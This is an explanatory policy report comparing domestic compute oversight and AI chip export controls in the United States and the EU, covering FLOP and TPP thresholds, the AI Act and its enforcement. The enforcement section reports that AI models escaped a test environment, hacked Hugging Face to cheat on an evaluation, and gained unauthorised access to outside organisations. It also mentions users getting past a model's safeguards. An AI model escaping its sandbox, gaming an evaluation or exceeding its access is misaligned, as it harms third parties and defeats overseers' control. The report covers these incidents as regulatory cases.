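# Domestic compute oversight and outward chip controls in the EU, China and the UK, compared with the United States

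## What is the American pattern, and how can others be compared with it?

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Governments use compute to influence AI in two ways. Domestic oversight requires developers at home to report, file, test or seek approval for their models. Outward measures govern which chips, chipmaking machines and materials, software and know-how may leave the country.

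The United States restricts chip exports heavily but places few legal requirements on its own developers. The UK has also required licences for exports of advanced AI chips since April 2024, and the EU since November 2025. Whether the American asymmetry in strictness between export controls and domestic rules is unusual therefore depends on both kinds of rules in each jurisdiction.

### Why compute attracts regulators

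Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone with a copy of the data or algorithms can send it abroad in seconds, but compute requires physical chips, which customs officers can count. A data centre full of chips is also hard to hide because of the electricity it draws. Very few firms control the supply of these chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips that train large models, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. A stage of production that so few firms control is called a chokepoint, and a government with authority over one of those firms can cut off buyers in other countries.

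Training compute also roughly predicts a model's capabilities, since more of it has generally produced more capable models. A regulator can therefore identify the models likely to be strongest before anyone has tested them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses American exports, applies this reasoning to military risks in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau says that enough chips in one data centre can train or run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

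Training compute is only a rough predictor of what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computation. A fixed threshold therefore misses a larger number of capable models each year, while cheaper chips bring more firms over it. Regulators also cannot tell from a chip's speed what it will be used for. The same hardware can rank products for an online shop or help to plan a cyberattack, and the bureau exempted commercial recommender systems from its newest rule because they pose less of a threat.

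Oversight of training runs applies to the developer, while chip controls apply to the seller, before any model exists. Through oversight, an authority learns that a model exists, how its developer tested it and who can access its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Where the law allows, the authority can also demand changes or block a release. Under a chip control, the licensing officer sees the buyer, the quantity and the stated use, but has little control over the chips after they ship. Such a control can keep a foreign laboratory short of hardware without officials learning what that laboratory, or any laboratory at home, is building. Rented computing complicates this division, because a company that cannot buy a chip may still use one over the internet.

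### Measuring a training run and a chip

Laws on training runs count floating-point operations, or FLOP: single arithmetic steps, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty or presumption applies. For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, the standard estimate is:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

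Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how the parameter should change takes about four more operations. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that American rules have used. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count in the formula. The estimate also leaves out later rounds of training, so lawmakers have to decide whether to count those.

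Export rules rate the chip instead. Their measure is Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A chip's TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and the factor of two is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip that can perform 500 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000. If it runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, the product is again 16,000. When the products differ, the highest one counts. TPP measures peak speed, so it stays the same however much the chip is used, while a training run's FLOP total builds up over weeks or months.

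### American chip controls from 2022 to late 2026

The present controls began in October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau has since expanded them intermittently to keep companies headquartered in China from the compute that frontier models need. The first version restricted chips based on both their speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower links, and in 2023 the bureau dropped the link test and used TPP instead, both in total and per unit of chip area. The controls also cover chips made in foreign factories with American technology, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

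Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Two and a half years later, exporters were still asking whether this rule applied, and the bureau confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to require a license for exports of advanced chips to every country. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes this policy, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Companies from a list of close partners, including the UK and ten of the EU's 27 members, could use an exception. Most other countries each had a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,000 of the 16,000-TPP chips in the example above,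 and the bureau would refuse applications beyond that. Applications for China and other countries under an American arms embargo faced a presumption of denial from the start. The rule also added an export control on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, an unusual use of a training-compute threshold in an outward control.

Exporters never had to comply with the 2025 rule. The deadline was 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A draft replacement would have sorted buyers worldwide by order size. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the press obtained the draft on 5 March 2026, chipmakers' shares fell, and the administration had withdrawn it by 13 March. The 2025 rule, including its control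 on model weights, was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026.

Sales to China itself became easier in the meantime. Until January 2026 the bureau presumed it would deny licences for advanced chips. Since 15 January it has considered some applications case by case, including those for Nvidia's H200. The conditions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, are proof that American customers have enough supply, testing by a third party in the United States, and safeguards on who the customer is and who can use the chips remotely. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips above those limits still face a presumption of denial.

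Fudan's commentary describes the dispute over this change. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argued that the bureau can hardly verify what happens to chips once they reach a competitor, so conditions such as a ban on military use do little to stop China's stock of compute from growing. The argument for selling is that a complete cut-off would speed up the development of Chinese substitutes, while slower American chips keep Chinese buyers dependent and behind. Which side is right depends mainly on how soon China could make enough good chips of its own, which the licensing rule does not establish.

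By contrast, the rule of 19 November 2026 restricts compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million TPP, summed over data centres that work as one, which is equivalent to 750 of the 16,000-TPP chips. Running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster of that size would need about a year to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run and more than ten years for 10^26. The export rule therefore applies to far less hardware than anyone would use for the training runs that American law has singled out at home. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the bureau will judge applications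 case by case.

The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Some members of Congress want further controls. One bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt matching controls.

### American oversight at home

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including the results of its safety tests and how its weights were protected. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional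 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the rescission as part of a turn from AI safety towards AI security.

Two states have since passed laws that use the same threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and all developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Its duties are due to begin in January 2027 and include reporting incidents within 72 hours. Both laws rely on disclosure and fines, and neither requires developers to get approval before training.

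Congress may yet override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kelley (2026) noted in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal programmes into law. The Justice Department has intervened in a suit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). By September, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

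Federal oversight in late 2026 rests mainly on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June. Developers may give agencies access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. The order contains no compute threshold, and Section 3(c) rules out using the framework as a basis for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

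The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, warned that the design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days prove too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, without a public definition or anyone outside the agency to catch mistakes.

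Other federal arrangements are voluntary too. The Commerce Department already ran a programme for testing models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Its standards institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major models, but the agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for publishing the results. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced an accord with the industry on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

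One episode does not fit this pattern well. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national's access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) traced the order to reports that users could get past Fable's safeguards and produce cybersecurity threats, and said the company had 90 minutes to comply. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

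The department used export law, which is meant for things that leave the country, to take an American product off the market. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, identified two grounds: a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation that lets the bureau inform a particular company that it needs a licence. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Commerce later authorised release to specific trusted partners.

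### The tests for every government

A comparison should start with whether developers have a legal duty at all, and whether compute triggers it. Developers face consequences for ignoring a duty, but not for ignoring an invitation. A government can also supervise AI closely based on some other criterion, such as whether a service reaches the public, and a search for FLOP thresholds alone would miss that. The United States has no federal duty, but California imposes one above 10^26 FLOP and New York is about to.

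Powers to inspect or stop need to be divided further, by what an authority can do and when. An authority may be able to receive a document, demand more information, test a model, enter a data centre, or halt training or release. Many that can receive documents cannot halt either one. A power that begins at release cannot stop a training run. Executive Order 14409 gives agencies access to a finished or nearly finished model if its developer agrees, but no power over the training run that produced it.

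An outward control requires a licence to export listed items, and it becomes a denial only when officials refuse permission. Refusal rates are hard to interpret, however. Reuters reported that in the 2022 budget year the American authorities approved 69.9 per cent of all licence applications involving China and denied or returned the other 30.1 per cent. An application is "returned without action" when the bureau sends it back undecided, often for lack of information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, showed that the approval rate depends on whether these returns are counted. If half of that 30.1 per cent had been returns, the approval rate among decided cases would have been about 82 per cent.

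Figures for AI chips alone are rarer. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to House committee records in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and both companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing. The remaining chips were not necessarily refused, because applications can also be pending or returned. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so the approvals should not be counted as deliveries.

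It also matters which country's firms carry the burden. A chip control reduces domestic exporters' sales, but its target is the foreign buyer. A reporting duty on developers may fall on domestic firms, foreign firms that sell into the market, or both. The November 2026 rule treats companies differently by nationality. In the five newly restricted countries, a company with an American headquarters or parent can receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction, while local companies need one. Limits on foreign chips entering a government's own market are import restrictions, so they belong in a separate column.

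Each of these questions needs one answer for the law on paper and another for the law in use, because the two can diverge in either direction. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months without being enforced, so anyone reading only the text would have thought Washington was licensing advanced chip exports to the whole world. With Executive Order 14409, reading only the text could lead someone to underestimate the government's control. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called the order voluntary in form but stressed the mechanisms behind it, including the NSA's benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. Developers that saw Anthropic lose two products in one evening also have a reason to volunteer.

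Officials can also change a rule's effect without changing its text. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China. Companies' own decisions also affect what is shipped. By 18 November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A lack of shipments is therefore poor evidence of strict licensing. Governments seldom publish licensing decisions chip by chip, and Reuters called the House committee's release unusual. Where no such records exist for a government, its outward controls can be scored firmly as written but only provisionally as applied.

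## What does the EU require once a model passes its compute threshold?

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of large models, with training compute as the main trigger. The United States has no such law at federal level. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in May 2026. Most of the Act deals with uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices. One chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products, and it has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office. The duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that trained the model and placed it on the EU market.

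### The lines at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Commission guidelines of 18 July 2025, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had set the figure at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100 of the 16,000-TPP chips from the earlier example would reach 10^23 FLOP in about a month.

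The threshold is only an indication, and Freshfields, another law firm, lists exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech or enlarges images is excluded however much compute was used to train it, while a model below the threshold can be included if it is broad and competent enough. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

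The heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and classifies it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July, still includes this threshold after the amendments of May 2026. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a month would take about 10,000 of the same chips.

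According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, the cumulative total includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data and fine-tuning before release. The standard estimate from parameters and tokens covers only the main run, so it gives a minimum. A developer whose main run stops just short of 10^25 floating-point operations may still pass the threshold through later fine-tuning.

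### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they usually know before a run ends whether it will pass 10^25. The Commission can therefore learn of a model while it is still in training, earlier than American agencies can expect to under Executive Order 14409. After notifying the Commission, the developer can continue without waiting for an answer.

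The provider can use the notification to contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. It has to show that the model is an exception because of its specific characteristics, despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

Lawyers disagree about how much room this leaves providers to contest the classification. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets any one of the listed conditions, and one of them is having high-impact capabilities. On that wording, a provider that concedes its model has these capabilities cannot avoid the classification. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) defends a narrower reading, on which a model must also present systemic risk as the Act separately defines it. The rebuttal clause supports the narrower reading because it lets providers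 argue about risk as well as capability, although the list of conditions in Article 51 supports the broader one.

The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute and the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this route exists because a model short of the state of the art can still pose systemic risk through its reach, or through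 scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and act in several steps.

ESM3, a model that generates proteins, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk despite this, partly because of the specific type of data it takes in and produces. President Biden's rescinded executive order would have covered such a model automatically under its lower threshold for biological data. The EU has no separate threshold for biology, so the Commission would have to designate ESM3 individually.

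### Firms that modify someone else's model

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data. The guidelines treat such a company as a provider only if it changes the model significantly, and they use compute to test this too. The modification must take more than a third of the compute that went into the original, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

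If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model in the systemic-risk category and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Customising a model normally takes far less compute than the threshold, so the rule keeps almost all downstream firms out of the model chapter. It also leaves a gap, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards without reaching the threshold. However, the guidelines call the compute criterion indicative, and the Commission could look at the effect of the change instead.

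### The duties, the Code of Practice and the fines

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements if their models fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

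Above it, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks it could cause in the EU
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

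The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or what level of risk is too high. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail in three chapters, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. Meta refused to sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

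A company that signs and follows the Code could still be found to have broken the law. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Code carries no such presumption and that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

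Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. Withholding information, giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model can itself lead to a fine.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for now the AI Office can fully enforce the duties only for newer models.

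### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the European Commission could not enforce them. The AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk and impose fines. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission still describes the dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

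The Commission can take a finished model off the European market, but none of the listed powers lets it stop a training run. The developer could go on training the model and selling it elsewhere.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit with these powers had only 36 people. By October, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

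The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers under the Act. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

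Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the contents to the news site Euractiv. According to its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how laboratories stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what the laboratories do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission sent nothing to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright, which suggests that in its first weeks the AI Office sent formal requests to more companies about copyright than about systemic risk.

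Two incidents in the summer then gave the AI Office its first difficult case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in third-party software and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stan, they did so to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

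Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on Euronews reporting. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026), a German news agency story, had already described a demand for information from the two firms on 9 October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a November report of additional questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

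The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. On the public record, the Commission has used only the mildest of its formal powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. No American federal agency can do as much under a standing law on frontier models, although the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June went much further.

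### Whose models are above 10^25?

Providers declare their compute to the Commission, but outsiders have to estimate it. The most thorough public set of estimates is Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which has 33 entries and runs to about mid-2025. Epoch searched recent releases, leaderboards and popular downloads, then graded its confidence in each estimate. The grades are sorted below by the developer's home country.

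| Developer's home | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| China | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 9 | 14 | 10 | 33 |

Very little of this is strictly confirmed. Only one total, for Inflection-2, comes from the developer's announcement. The other eight high-precision figures are calculations, mostly from published parameter counts and amounts of training data. One of these, for Llama 4 Behemoth, is preliminary, as Meta was still training the model. For low-precision entries, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that missed the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Eight of the ten speculative entries have no figure. Epoch included them because they performed well and their developers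 had enough hardware. It also names 22 other models that are probably below the threshold but that it cannot rule out.

Both European entries come from the French company Mistral, and neither has a high-precision estimate. Epoch used training cost and the rental price of chips to estimate Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25, which is 10 per cent above the threshold. It puts Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. If the true figures were lower by a factor of 2.2, both models would fall below the threshold. Europe therefore probably had two models above the threshold in mid-2025, and possibly none, not counting the 22 uncertain cases.

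At least 31 of the 33 models, or 94 per cent, came from outside the EU, and nearly four in five were American. The AI Act is legally a form of domestic oversight, since it applies equally to French and Californian providers that sell in the EU market. But its systemic-risk rules apply almost entirely to foreign developers. Both companies that the Commission questioned in the autumn are American.

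A US federal law with the same content and threshold would have fallen mostly on American companies, while the EU's strict duties at 10^25 clearly affect only one European company. Even so, France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), who covers regulation for the news service MLex. The burden may be divided differently at 10^23, where the duties are lighter and many more models qualify.

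The list is about a year and a half old. Almost all of the models on it reached the market before August 2025, so they are still in the transition period and the AI Office's full powers do not yet cover them. The number of models above the threshold has also grown since then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolated from past releases to a median of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. The number of regulated models may differ, since some will never be sold in the EU and the Commission may designate others below the threshold. A rise of that size would still leave a unit of 36 people with several models per person.

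### What the threshold does not reach

The Commission has no independent measurement of training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that compute rules in the EU and elsewhere rely on figures that developers report themselves. A provider that undercounts, or leaves out a stage of training, may never enter the category unless somebody notices. The Commission can designate a model it discovers by other means, but outsiders can establish little from published information, as Epoch's difficulties show. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, The Future Society and other groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify compute and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties now depend on self-declaration.

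The duties also apply only if the developer offers the model in the EU. A developer in Texas must comply if it does so, but it has no duties to the AI Office for a model it keeps out of Europe, however large the training run. The location of the data centre makes no difference. The Commission therefore learns about models coming to the European market, and only incidentally about the computing that takes place in Europe.

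Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. The AI Office would therefore not oversee a system built only for a defence ministry, but the provider of a commercial model that an army also buys must still meet its civilian obligations.

The exclusion for research is already in dispute. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers them. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exclusion means the Act doesn't cover testing. People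 familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg, in a report cited by Stanciuc, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they took place during internal research.

Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on timing. The definition excludes models before they are placed on the market, so a model already on sale in Europe does not obviously leave the Act's scope whenever its developer tests it. Stan described Sol, one of the two escaped OpenAI models, as the company's flagship. If Sol was on the European market when it attacked Hugging Face, the exemption is a weak defence. The lawyers have a better case for an unreleased model, but that would be awkward for the EU because its rules would be weakest in the period when developers know least about what a model can do.

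The threshold also does not count inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks after training. More inference compute can improve performance without adding to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor the rescinded American order attached any duty to inference compute. The paper draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to obtain frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model or use unusually large amounts of compute at inference.

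### Should the threshold change?

EU lawmakers settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, which OpenAI released that year, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly twice the threshold. By early 2025 Epoch put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens more models would probably pass it within months. If the category is for the most advanced models, a threshold so far below the frontier no longer identifies them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) calls both 10^25 and 10^26 arbitrary and without scientific grounding.

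Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to measure. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and under that definition the threshold should rise as those models advance. But some of the risks that worry regulators do not depend on how models compare. Help with building a biological weapon is no less dangerous because a newer model gives better help. A regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Article 51 requires the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, but the stated aim is for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", which favours the comparative definition and a higher threshold.

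A common proposal is to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. On Epoch's mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have an estimate above that level. Both Mistral models would have dropped out, and the systemic-risk duties would have applied to no European model on the list unless the Commission designated one. The AI Office's caseload would fall only temporarily. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, about half its forecast for 10^25. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore only about halve the eventual caseload, and without regular reviews the same complaint would return.

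The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act, through a delegated act, which the law empowers it to adopt itself. The law requires it to amend the thresholds "when necessary" but sets no date or formula. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on plans for an update, Bertuzzi reported, and it preferred to keep the matter separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, despite pressure from experts and governments.

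There is a good case for keeping a simple trigger. Unlike a capability test, a compute figure requires neither a model to test nor an agreed method. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compute is most useful for initially selecting models for closer evaluation, and a threshold set below the frontier would be cautious but could create unnecessary burdens. With a fixed number, companies also know in advance whether the duties apply to them. If regulators had to judge every model's capabilities before any duty began, providers could contest the method each time, and the AI Office would have to do its hardest work before it had the right to the information it needs.

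The AI Act already has ways to correct for a crude compute threshold. Providers of models above it can rebut their classification, and models below it can be designated individually. Each case takes staff time. With the threshold at 10^25, the AI Office has to spend some of that time on models well behind the frontier, which leaves less for finding models such as ESM3 below the threshold. The evidence for keeping a compute threshold is stronger than the evidence for keeping it at its 2023 level.

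## Does the EU restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines?

Since 15 November 2025, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, out of the EU. Controls on chipmaking machines are older, and the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines from China since 2019. These export rules are separate from the AI Act, which puts duties on developers who sell models in Europe.

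The claim was roughly right until late 2025. The EU has a common list of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and exporters need a licence for anything on it. For years the list rated computers by their "adjusted peak performance", which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI models mostly run on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and a chip that could handle nothing longer than 16 bits scored zero regardless of its speed.

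### What the chip entries cover

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added the new entries when it replaced the whole list. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers integrated circuits with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. Entry 4A507 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain these circuits, which is necessary because AI chips are usually shipped on circuit boards or inside servers. The controls also cover used goods, so a data centre that sells old servers abroad may need a licence.

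The EU uses the same TPP formula as the American rules. Exporters add up the performance of all the processing units on the circuit and must use the speed for "dense" calculations. Sales brochures often give a figure twice as high, for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. A chip advertised at 1,000 trillion sparse 8-bit operations a second therefore has a TPP of 4,000, not 8,000, and needs no licence under this entry.

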